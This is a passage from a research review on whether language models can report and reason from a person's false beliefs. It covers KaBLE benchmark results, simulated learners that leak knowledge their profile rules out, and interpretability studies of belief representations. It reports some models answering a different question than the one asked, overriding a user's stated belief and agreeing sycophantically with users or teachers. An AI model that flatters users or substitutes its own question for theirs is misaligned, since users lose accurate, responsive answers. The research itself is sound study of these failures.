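Results for other verbs fit this account. Models scored about 15 points higher on "I seriously doubt that p. Do I seriously doubt that p?" when p was false. Someone who doubts a false claim is right, so a model that checks the user's opinion against the facts would tend to answer "Yes". If false sentences were simply harder to process, models should have scored lower on them here too.

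The models differ much less in stored knowledge than in how often they confirm that a speaker holds a false belief. The table compares six of the ten models. The fact-check score is for "I believe that p. Is it true that p?", averaged over true and false sentences. The other columns are for "Do I believe that p?"

| Model | Fact check | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, told not to check facts |
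|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 88% | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 90% | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 85% | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 86% | 51% | 92% |

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B are almost equally good at telling whether p is true, but their scores on reporting the user's false beliefs differ by 60 points. Adding one instruction closes nearly all of that gap, so the gap doesn't come from a difference in how many of these facts the models have stored.

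Nguyen and Salim also measured the models' attention and found that, in nine of the ten, the final token of the prompt attended more to the claim when the model went on to answer wrongly than when it answered correctly. They then reduced the attention to the claim while the model wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at recognising false claims fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models improved by about a point at most, or got worse.

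By the definition used here, these errors are contamination, because the stored fact changes the answer about the believer. But they seem to occur mostly because the model answers whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. The model may still have correctly represented the user's belief. Some contamination may remain even when the model answers the right question. When the instruction ruled out fact-checking, the ten models still averaged 94.5% on true claims and 80.7% on false ones, though part of that difference may come from models that ignored the instruction. The three that reached 100% look like cases of override. These scores wouldn't show a smaller effect, such as a slight fall in the probability of "Yes".

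### Whether the models knew that p was false

A false belief conflicts with a stored fact only if the model has stored the fact. Many of KaBLE's false sentences are true sentences with a small edit, and a model could easily fail to detect an error such as the wrong number in a pope's name. The 15 models in the preprint passed the direct check on only 74.5% of the false sentences. GPT-3.5 passed it on fewer than half, according to Dolan.

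This makes contamination look smaller than it is. If a stored fact causes errors only when the model recognises the sentence as false, the preprint's drop of about 14 points on third-person beliefs comes entirely from 74.5% of the items. The drop on those items is then 14 ÷ 0.745, or about 19 points. The drop may be even larger, because a model passes the direct check by answering "Undeterminable", so the 74.5% includes some sentences that the model treated as doubtful rather than false.

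The correction only raises the newer models' third-person drop from 1.6 to about 1.7, because they passed the check on 91.5% of false sentences. They recognised more of the falsehoods than the older models did, so stored facts had more opportunities to interfere, but interfered less. This is the best evidence in KaBLE against the idea that knowing the truth prevents a model from reporting what James believes. However, newer models are also better at following instructions, which could have hidden an effect of their greater knowledge.

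Because KaBLE includes every sentence in a direct fact check, a proper correction could keep only the sentences that a given model recognises as false and score its belief answers on those. Nguyen and Salim leave the relation between belief tracking and each model's knowledge to future work. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) applied a strict filter of this kind in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They kept an item only if the model, with no claim in the prompt, answered "Yes" when asked about the true fact and "No" when asked about the false alternative. They excluded two of their 18 models because too few items passed the filter.

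True beliefs also aren't a neutral baseline, because when James believes something true, the stored fact supports the answer "Yes". Part of the accuracy gap between true and false beliefs could therefore come from stored facts helping with the true ones rather than interfering with the false ones. A control with imaginary entities would separate these effects, but KaBLE doesn't have one.

### Odd questions and hedged answers

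People rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it. A cooperative listener who hears "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" might guess that the speaker wants to know whether p is true. The question about James is more like an ordinary reading exercise, which may be one reason models do better with it.

The question's oddness can't produce the gap by itself, since the question is equally odd when p is true. Nguyen and Salim also found that some questions at least as unnatural, such as "I am 80% confident that p. Am I 80% confident that p?", cause much less trouble. With stated confidence from 0% to 80%, the five largest models scored at least 73% on false claims, and usually above 90%. At 100% confidence, their scores on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points. Perhaps a partial percentage makes it obvious that the question is about the speaker's state of mind, while complete certainty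 prompts models to challenge the claim. Either way, oddness probably contributes by making it easier to mistake the question for one about p.

The problem can persist with more natural wording. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, the study's senior author, describes telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. Zou says ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth. The correct answer is "10%" rather than "Yes", and a tutor or doctor might plausibly need this kind of answer. This is a single example, without a score or a comparison with a true belief.

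A model might hedge by choosing the third option, "Undeterminable", especially since nobody can see into another person's mind. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid, another expert whom Science Media Centre Spain consulted, warns that training models to be more cautious could make them less useful. On KaBLE, a more cautious model could answer "Undeterminable" more often, which counts as an error on the main belief questions.

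Two results suggest that hedging is a small part of the problem. In Nguyen and Salim's sample, only 2.1% of the chains of reasoning treated the belief as too subjective to determine. On the "really" question, "Undeterminable" counts as correct, so hedging doesn't lower the score. Dolan reports that adding "really" still reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%, so the model must have been answering "No" much more often. The word "really" invites doubt about whether the speaker is sincere, however, so the drop doesn't show that the model had lost track of what the user said.

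The order of the options doesn't explain the low score on false beliefs either. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B scored 33% with the original order, 35% when Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to the second position, and 36% when they moved it to the third.

### Training assistants to correct users

A plausible cause of the gap between first-person and third-person belief is how companies turn a raw language model into an assistant. A user who says "I believe that antibiotics cure flu" is usually better off hearing that they don't, but there is no need to correct James because he isn't in the conversation. Training that rewards accuracy could therefore teach a model to correct a false "I believe", whatever the question was. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that instruction data that emphasizes accuracy may be responsible.

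A model can acknowledge what someone believes and also correct it. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, in reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain, argues that a model should register the speaker's belief first and check the fact afterwards. Zou told Dolan that a tutor has to recognise a student's confusion in order to help with it. KaBLE's answer format makes it harder to do both, because a model can write anything in its reasoning but must end with one option, and there is no "Yes, but p is false". A model with a strong habit of correction may choose "No" as the closest option to an objection. Free-text answers would show how often that happens.

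The best experimental support comes from a study of a related question, whether models accept a user's false claim as true. Du and colleagues put 3,462 false claims into 19 kinds of wording, such as "London is the capital of France", "Remember that London is the capital of France" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They counted a model as accepting the claim if it then answered "Yes" about London and "No" about Paris. The score was the share of acceptances among all answers that consistently followed either the claim or the stored fact.

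Among models with up to 30 billion parameters, assistant-trained models generally accepted fewer false claims from users than the base models they came from, though training made Qwen3-8B 18.1% more accepting. Larger Llama and Gemma models also accepted fewer false claims than smaller ones.

The ideal reader would reject the claim about London and still report that the brother believes it. "My brother believes..." was among the least persuasive wordings, as it should be if a model distinguishes a report of a belief from a statement of fact. But Du and colleagues didn't ask the models what the brother believes.

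Assistant training can't be the whole explanation, because all ten of Nguyen and Salim's models had received it. Gemma 3 27B still confirmed 97% of the user's false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed 33%. If training is the cause, its details matter a great deal. Raw models might also do worse on "Do I believe" than on "Does James believe" simply because questions about James are common in reading exercises. Giving KaBLE to the same models before and after assistant training would test this directly.

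### Right answers for the wrong reason

Since the correct answer to all of the main belief questions is "Yes", a model can answer correctly without attributing a belief to anyone. Nguyen and Salim quote a chain of reasoning in which Llama 3.1 8B describes the question as asking whether the statement is true, notes that the prompt has already given it as true, and answers "Yes". Llama misread the question just as Gemma did with the First Crusade, but it accepted the user's confident, false claim, so its answer was marked correct.

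An assistant that tends to agree with its users would also do well on KaBLE. For first-person beliefs, one can check for this by asking "I believe that p. Is it true that p?" A model that answered "Yes" to everything would score 100% on whether the user believes p and 50% on whether p is true. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 97% and 91%, so agreement alone can't explain its results.

In KaBLE, the model is never told that James believes p and then asked whether p is true. The contrast questions involve two people, but they are always about the one who holds the belief. A model could therefore answer every third-person question correctly by saying "Yes" whenever the question repeats a sentence from the prompt. Changing the last question to "Does Mary believe that p?" would be enough to detect this strategy.

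## Reasoning from a character's false belief

Repeating the prompt isn't enough to work out which country Anna would fly to in order to see the Eiffel Tower, because the prompt mentions neither Italy nor France. The model has to reason:

1. Anna believes the tower is in Rome, as the prompt states.
2. Rome is in Italy, which the model has stored and Anna presumably knows.
3. So Anna would fly to Italy.

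If "Paris" replaces "Rome" in the first step, the same reasoning ends in France.

### What else Anna believes

The prompt doesn't say that Anna knows where Rome is. She could think it is in France, in which case she would fly to France after all. Readers normally assume that a character shares common knowledge unless the text suggests otherwise, but this assumption settles only some questions about Anna.

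| Question | What the answer depends on | Does the text settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which country would she fly to? | Whether she knows that Rome is in Italy | Nearly |
| Which language would she expect to hear near the tower? | Whether she knows what people speak in Rome | Nearly |
| Does she think French engineers built it? | Whether she has misplaced a French tower or takes it for an Italian one | No |
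| What does she think stands on its real site in Paris? | Nothing in the prompt | No |

If a model answers that Anna credits French engineers, it hasn't made an error, and the answer isn't evidence of contamination. Experimenters can measure contamination only with questions that have one reasonable answer given the text. Open-ended "what if" questions also allow more than one answer. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes them as underspecified, with several plausible outcomes, but many existing tests compare the reply with a single reference answer.

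Which beliefs go together depends partly on what people actually believe. Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, used a survey to map how opinions on 64 topics relate to each other. They then gave role-playing models an opinion on one topic and compared their other opinions with those of the survey's respondents. Demographic details alone didn't make the models' opinions match the respondents'. Adding a single opinion greatly improved the match on related topics, but not on unrelated ones. The study covered opinions rather than factual mistakes, but a similar survey could show what people who misplace the Eiffel Tower believe about its builders.

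### Earlier work on false premises

Researchers have also studied this kind of reasoning without a character, by asking what would follow if a false premise were true. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France while retrieving the stored fact that the tower is in Paris.

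The main test used yes-or-no questions about causes and effects. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored at least 90% when the premise agreed with their stored knowledge, but close to 50%, the score for guessing, when it contradicted that knowledge. Ambiguous questions may explain some of the difficulty. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether it promotes the growth of cacti. A careful reader could defend either answer.

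Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers on an invented set of facts and then fine-tuned them on such questions. The models quickly learned to answer with whatever the premise named, which is right when the premise puts Paris in Italy and the question is where the Eiffel Tower would be. They never did well on questions where the premise was irrelevant, such as where the Eiffel Tower would be if New York were in Canada. A belief test could include the same check by saying that Anna thinks New York is in Canada and asking where she would fly to see the Eiffel Tower. A model that answered "Canada" would be repeating the prompt rather than reasoning from Anna's belief.

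A counterfactual premise also changes more than a character's false belief does. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, Anna would find it there, but if she only believes it is, she flies to Italy and doesn't find it. The model must use her belief to predict where she goes and the tower's real location to predict whether she finds it.

### Predicting Anna and speaking as Anna

A researcher can ask the model to predict where Anna would fly, or tell it to speak as Anna and ask where she is flying. The model can state both Anna's belief and the truth before it makes a prediction, but when it speaks as Anna it must give the mistaken answer as its own, and any sign of the truth in its reply is an error.

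Models can be much better at describing a character's limits than at keeping to them. In Zhang's scenes, a role-playing model has to withhold a secret that its character couldn't perceive. Ten of the 11 open-weight models were right at least 87% of the time when asked, out of character, whether the character could understand the speech. But when the models played the character in scenes where they had answered this correctly, they used the secret in 68% of replies, after a correction for lucky guesses.

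The secret also changed what characters did. Four of the models had to choose which of two places the character would search. Changing the secret from one place to the other shifted the models' choices by 49 to 63 percentage points, although the character had no access to the secret.

Speaking in the first person explains little of this, since models revealed the secret only 6 points less often when Zhang asked them to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of role-playing. Zhang also cites work by Gu and colleagues in which models correctly stated what a story character knew but wrongly predicted what the character would do. So a model's correct report of Anna's belief is weak evidence that it will predict her actions correctly.

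Most of the leading commercial models rarely revealed the secrets. In the four main conditions, the corrected rate never exceeded 1% for GPT-6 Sol or 5.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, though it reached 36% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the open-weight models, Zhang reduced the average rate in a second set of scenes from 61% to zero by replacing the secret in the prompt with whatever the character could observe. Editing the prompt can't remove "Paris" in Anna's case, because it is stored in the model's weights.

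### Answering as a programmer with a misconception

Simulated learners provide a closer test, because the model playing the learner has usually stored the knowledge it must not use. Trainee teachers can practise on simulated learners, and developers can try out teaching material on them. Many simulated learners have a misconception, a false general belief that produces a predictable pattern of wrong answers. To play such a learner, a model has to work out what the misconception implies for each new problem.

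Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, took 30 misconceptions about Python from a public catalogue. Claude Fable 5 wrote a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false question for each, and the researchers checked all 60 questions and revised four.

In one example, a program starts with an empty list and tests two conditions joined by "and": whether the list contains anything, and whether its first item is 1. Python stops after the first condition because it is false, and the program prints "safe". A beginner who thinks Python always checks both conditions would expect an error, since an empty list has no first item. As with "Italy", the model can reach this answer only by combining the character's false belief, here about "and", with accurate knowledge, here of empty lists.

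Yeltekin and Bauer asked 13 models first to solve the problems, then to answer them as someone with the misconception would. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Solved correctly when asked to | Gave the misconception's answer | Gave the correct answer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 86.7% | 11.6% |
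| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.0% | 61.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-coder 30B | 96.7% | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 38.3% | 55.0% |

A model could do fairly well here by solving each problem and then avoiding the correct answer. This always works on true-or-false questions. On multiple-choice questions, however, if a model picked wrong options at random, up to about a third of all answers would be mistakes that the misconception doesn't predict. No model made such mistakes more than 13.3% of the time, and Opus 5 made none.

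A model that knows the right answer can still give the mistaken one when it is supposed to. Opus 5 solved all 60 problems when asked to, and gave the misconception's answer to 58 of them when it was supposed to be mistaken. Qwen2.5 7B could solve fewer, but it lapsed into the correct answer more often than any other model. If the strength of stored knowledge alone caused these lapses, Opus 5 should have lapsed more often than Qwen2.5 7B.

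Qwen3-coder, a version of Qwen3 for programming, began by assuming the misconception, but partway through its reasoning it tried to solve the problem correctly instead. Yeltekin and Bauer attribute this to its training on large amounts of correct code. The plain Qwen3 of the same size did much better, which supports their explanation, but two other pairs of models show no consistent effect. The programming version of Qwen2.5 14B gave the misconception's answer to four fewer questions than the plain version, and the programming version of Qwen2.5 7B gave it to nine more.

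In a reversed version of the task, models saw a wrong answer and had to pick the misconception that explained it from a list of 30. Qwen3-coder chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. It had more trouble with the original task of answering as a programmer who held the misconception.

### Keeping a misconception when a teacher objects

A simulated pupil for teacher training also has to respond believably to corrections. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether models change their answers for the right reason. Suppose a pupil calculates 82 − 25 as 63 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The study compares three kinds of feedback:

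- **Targeted feedback** addresses the pupil's misconception, for example by explaining how to borrow from the tens.
- **Misaligned feedback** addresses a different misconception from the same area of mathematics.
- **Generic feedback** says only that the answer is wrong.

A pupil who holds the misconception should move to the correct answer mainly after targeted feedback. Do and colleagues measure this with a selective flip score:

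selective flip score = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

Here F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of replies that change to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score of 1 means the pupil always corrects the mistake after targeted feedback and never after the other two kinds. A score near 0 means the content of the feedback makes little difference.

They tested seven open-weight models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems and on real multiple-choice questions from school mathematics. These are some of the arithmetic results with the basic prompt.

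| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

Llama 3.3 70B has one of the higher scores, but mainly because it corrected itself less often when the teacher gave no details. It responded almost equally to the right explanation and the wrong one. Telling models to consider whether the feedback was relevant didn't help much, and no model scored above 0.14 in any condition.

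The models that corrected themselves most often after generic feedback had the lowest scores. Do and colleagues use that correction rate as a measure of capability and conclude that models that are better at solving problems simulate pupils less faithfully. But some of the correlation comes from the formula itself, because the score subtracts that same rate.

The prompt gave each model the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. A model that hadn't worked out the misconception couldn't tell which feedback was relevant. Do and colleagues therefore had the models explain the wrong answer before hearing from the teacher. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception, then abandoned it after any feedback.

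Training produced much larger changes than prompting. GPT-4o-mini generated example replies in which pupils corrected themselves after targeted feedback but otherwise kept their answer, argued for it or expressed confusion. Fine-tuning on these examples raised Qwen3 4B's score by 0.555 on arithmetic and 0.250 on the multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 0.447 and 0.090.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward. After targeted feedback, a reply received a reward of 1 if it reached the correct answer and −1 otherwise. After the other kinds of feedback, it received −0.5 if it reached the correct answer and 0.5 otherwise. With equal numbers of each kind of feedback, the average reward is two-thirds of the selective flip score, so it rises only when that score rises. This training further improved results in three of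 the four combinations of model and dataset. In the fourth, Llama on multiple-choice questions, the score also rose, but so did corrections after misaligned feedback.

Fine-tuning on one dataset also improved scores on the other, so the models learned more than specific replies. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean a simulated pupil is realistic. Do and colleagues didn't test real pupils, some of whom would surely find their own mistake after being told only that their answer was wrong.

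Simulators can also have a different training goal. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a simulator on whether it reaches the standard corrected answer under a tutor's guidance, because tutoring systems aim for that outcome. A model that re-solves every problem after any objection could score well on that measure.

### Competence leakage over a conversation

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils given much more detailed instructions. They call it competence leakage when a simulated learner shows knowledge or skill that it should lack under its assigned profile.

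One of the pupils, Raphael, has calculated 325 − 74 as 351. His profile says that he always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, doesn't understand borrowing, and will return to his own method even if the teacher explains another. The profile also lists what he knows, such as subtraction up to 20 and the names of the place values. The pupils in the other two scenarios are a first-grader who adds by drawing and counting, and a fifth-grader who believes that identifying an unknown powder requires testing all of its properties.

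The study analysed 3,339 utterances by simulated pupils in 130 conversations with human teachers. Xu and colleagues distinguish two forms of competence leakage:

- **Knowledge leakage:** the pupil uses knowledge or a method that the profile rules out. A teacher asks Raphael how many apples would remain if someone took 30 from 325, and he answers 295. By his own method, he should have said 315.
- **Metacognition leakage:** the pupil recognises a mistake or learns something against the profile's instructions. Offered a hint, Raphael says that he went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time.

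| Scenario | Violations of the profile | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Unknown powder | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

Pupils could also know too little. For example, Raphael might say "I don't know" when asked for 120 − 70, although his method gives 150. Competence leakage accounted for at most 44% of violations in the adding scenario, a smaller share than in the other two scenarios.

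The 488 violations make up 15% of the utterances. The researchers chose the 130 conversations because each contained at least one violation, so this percentage doesn't estimate how often simulated pupils fail in ordinary use. The sample can still show what form violations take.

To find out when leakage recurs, Xu and colleagues took cases from the subtraction and powder scenarios and put the teacher's last question to models again, with the same profile. Each model answered three times under four conditions. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the pupils originally, violated the profile at these rates:

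| What the model received besides the profile | Subtraction | Unknown powder |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question, reworded if necessary | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, as part of its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with its own earlier replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Most of the other models also did worse when given a conversation than when given a single question, so a test of isolated questions could miss many failures. But the selection of cases probably exaggerates the difference, because each question came from a conversation in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed. Restoring that conversation restores the conditions of the failure. The original replies may also contain earlier violations for the model to imitate. In the subtraction task, having the model write its own replies brought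 the rate most of the way back to the single-question figure.

More capable models generally violated the profile less often, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on single questions with high reasoning effort than with none, but worse in all three versions with a conversation. This may depend on the model or task. In Zhang's scenes, raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its use of secrets in one condition from 26% to 3%.

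### Why simulated learners lapse

A simulated learner may give a right answer that it shouldn't because stored knowledge interfered, because the model complied with the teacher, or because the description of the learner had too little detail to follow. Differences between the three studies help to separate these explanations. Yeltekin and Bauer stated the misconception and included no teacher. Do and colleagues included a teacher but withheld the misconception. Xu and colleagues included both a teacher and a detailed profile.

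A brief description of a character can account for very large errors in how a model simulates that character. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on a reading test. The prompt asked the model to answer as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11 and added that the pupil might not always be right. Real pupils averaged 68.7% in the main sample, while the models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%.

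However, the prompt didn't specify what this pupil would misunderstand. If most pupils answer a question correctly, the typical pupil's answer is the correct one. A model that always gave the typical answer could therefore score far above the average pupil, even if its stored knowledge didn't interfere.

In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should state explicitly what a simulated learner knows, what causes its errors and how its knowledge changes. They propose five levels of specification, from none to a model of the learner calibrated on data from real students. Raphael's profile comes close to the fourth level, in which stable misconceptions determine the errors. The models still violated the profile, so better descriptions are not a complete solution.

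Compliance is consistent with some of the lapses, such as Raphael's admission of a mistake when the teacher offers a hint. It can't explain Qwen3-coder's return to the correct solution, because there was no teacher to please. It also doesn't fully explain the results of Do and colleagues. A real pupil who wanted to please the teacher but didn't understand borrowing would often change to another wrong answer, whereas most of the models reached the right one more than 90% of the time after learning only that their answer was wrong.

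Do and colleagues also found that few replies simply agreed with the teacher, and most corrections included plausible mathematical reasoning. In one case, Qwen3-80B-Thinking received misaligned feedback and corrected itself by reasoning that absolute values can't be negative, a point that appeared only in the targeted feedback. The teacher's objection probably prompted the model to reconsider, but the correct answer came from what the model already knew. This resembles the failure that Nguyen and Salim found with stated beliefs, where models checked the claim instead of confirming that the user believed it.

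Opus 5's results show that a model doesn't have to "unknow" what it has learned to play a learner with a misconception, although Yuan and colleagues trace the underlying problem to models' inability to do so. The model has to work out what the misconception implies and give that answer, even if it also stores the correct one. Its choice of answer doesn't reveal whether its internal representation of the truth changed while it played the learner.

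The best evidence of interference without a teacher comes from simulated survey respondents. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play people who knew little about a subject and rate obscure but real items from 1 to 7. Each item had an invented counterpart with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. The prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item.

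Real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher on average than their twins, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.41. The ratings should have been similar if the models had kept their knowledge out of the answers. The difference was positive for all five models. In a separate check of two of the models, the simulated people never claimed to recognise a real item in 96 questions per model.

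This is close to an imaginary-entity control, and the prompt explicitly stated what the person didn't know. But the effect is small compared with the gap for a simulated expert who was free to use the model's knowledge, and who rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones. Some of the difference may also come from the names, since "husk" suggests a plant product even to someone who has never heard of psyllium. And the simulated people had no belief about the item, whereas Anna has a false one.

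A similar control for misconceptions could describe an invented programming language, including how its "and" works, and ask a model to answer as a beginner who misunderstands "and". The misconception and the reasoning would be the same as in the Python question, but the model would have no stored rule that contradicts the misconception. If Qwen3-coder followed the misconception much more often in the invented language than in Python, its knowledge of Python would be the likely cause of the difference.

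## How models separate a character's belief from reality internally

To find out how a model keeps a character's belief separate from the truth, researchers change part of the model's internal state while it processes a sentence, then check whether its answer changes. They do this because a correct answer alone doesn't show how the model kept the two separate. Most of these experiments use made-up situations, such as a character who is wrong about the colour of a cup.

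### Swapping part of a model's state

Suppose a model completes "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue", and answers "red" when "red" replaces "blue" in the first sentence. In activation patching, an experimenter saves the residual stream at one token during the red run and writes it over the residual stream at the same token in the blue run. If the answer changes to "red", the copied state was enough to determine it.

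The residual stream at a single token consists of thousands of numbers, which carry information about Anna, the cup and the grammar of the sentence as well as the colour. Copying all of them doesn't show which part holds the colour. Copying them one at a time rarely helps either, because a model usually spreads a piece of information across many of them.

Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for a small part of the state that is enough to change the answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a different set of coordinates. The method rotates the state into new coordinates, swaps a few of them between the two runs and rotates the result back. If it swaps only one, along a direction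 r of length 1, the calculation is:

new state = blue state + (red reading − blue reading) × r

A state's reading is its dot product with r. For example, a state of two numbers might be (3, 1) in the blue run and (1, 5) in the red run, with r = (0.6, 0.8).

- Blue reading: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6
- Red reading: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6
- New state: (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6)

The new state matches the red run along r and the blue run perpendicular to it. If the model now answers "red", r alone is enough to set the colour.

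The search starts with random directions and adjusts them over many pairs of sentences until the swap changes the answer as often as possible. The model's weights stay fixed. Experimenters then test the directions on new pairs and compare the results with those for random directions.

A successful swap can still mislead researchers about what the swapped directions represent. In the paper that introduced the method, directions that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog", turned out to consist of simpler representations of which words were present.

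### Reading and tracking characters' beliefs

In one test story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while Noor isn't looking. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B many such stories, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head to predict whether the statement was true in the story and whether the character believed it.

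Many attention heads contained enough information to tell whether the statement was true. For the character's belief, most heads gave accuracy no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers gave over 80%. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the outputs of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered questions about what characters believed.

| Direction of the push | Belief is true | Belief is false | Both versions of a story right |
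|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Weakening the model's representation of reality helped, but strengthening only its representation of the character's belief did not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the representation of reality may have outweighed that of the belief. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the push in the last row raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%. The share of stories with both answers right rose by only one percentage point, so much of the gain came from the model shifting towards a different answer rather than tracking beliefs better.

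Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model finds the answer in a simpler kind of story. Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B goes through roughly these steps:

1. While reading, it labels the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. Carla is the second character and coffee is the second drink.
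2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup alongside the label for the drink.
3. At the end of the question, it uses the labels for Carla and the cup to find the matching entry, and retrieves "second drink".
4. It uses that label to return to the second drink and fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. It is like finding a library book by its shelf mark, which appears both on the book and in the catalogue.

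The best evidence for this account comes from copying the model's state at the final token from one story into another. The experimenters took the state from a story in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer is the first drink. They copied it into the coffee story, where the first drink is beer but the right answer is not. When they copied the state after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the state already held the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", so the state at those layers must have held "first drink" rather than the name of a drink.

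If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses another lookback to bring information about Carla's actions into its answer about Bob. Prakash and colleagues found which layers do this but didn't fully establish what information those layers retrieve. They also analysed only stories that the model answered correctly, so the results don't show what goes wrong when belief tracking fails.

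### One value slot for belief and reality

These stories require the model to infer what each character believes, whereas the text states Anna's belief outright. A model may not store an asserted belief in the same way as a derived one. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compared the two using colours. For an asserted belief, the prompt says that Anna believes the cup is blue. For a derived belief, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The model then completes a sentence about what Anna or Carol thinks.

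They used distributed alignment search to find eight directions that control the answer for asserted beliefs and eight that control it for derived ones. Then they applied each set to the other kind of question and measured the transfer:

transfer = (effect on the other question − effect of random directions) ÷ (effect on its own question − effect of random directions)

A transfer score of 0 means that the directions for one question control the other no better than random directions do, and a score of 1 means that they control it as well as their own. In base models, which have had no assistant training, transfer ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. The two sets of directions overlapped in about three dimensions, and Steele and colleagues call this shared part of the state a value slot. Transfer can be unequal after assistant training. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the directions for asserted beliefs controlled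 derived beliefs with a transfer of only 0.47, while the directions for derived beliefs controlled asserted ones with a transfer of 0.89.

Models fill the slot differently for beliefs the prompt asserts and beliefs they must derive from what a character saw. When the experimenters changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. When they added a clause about what someone saw to a prompt that asserted a belief, Qwen kept its answer in all cases and Mistral-7B in 95%. Steele and colleagues propose that the lookback found by Prakash and colleagues fills the slot for derived beliefs. However, Steele and colleagues inferred the visibility step from the effects of changing the text and did not locate it inside the model.

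If the slot held only beliefs, changing it would not change answers about reality. To test this, Steele and colleagues used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model had to finish either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They varied the order of the first two sentences so that the model couldn't succeed by always repeating the last colour. Directions that controlled the answer about Anna also controlled the answer about reality almost as well.

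| Base model | Correct about Anna | Correct about reality | Transfer between belief and reality |
|---|---|---|---|
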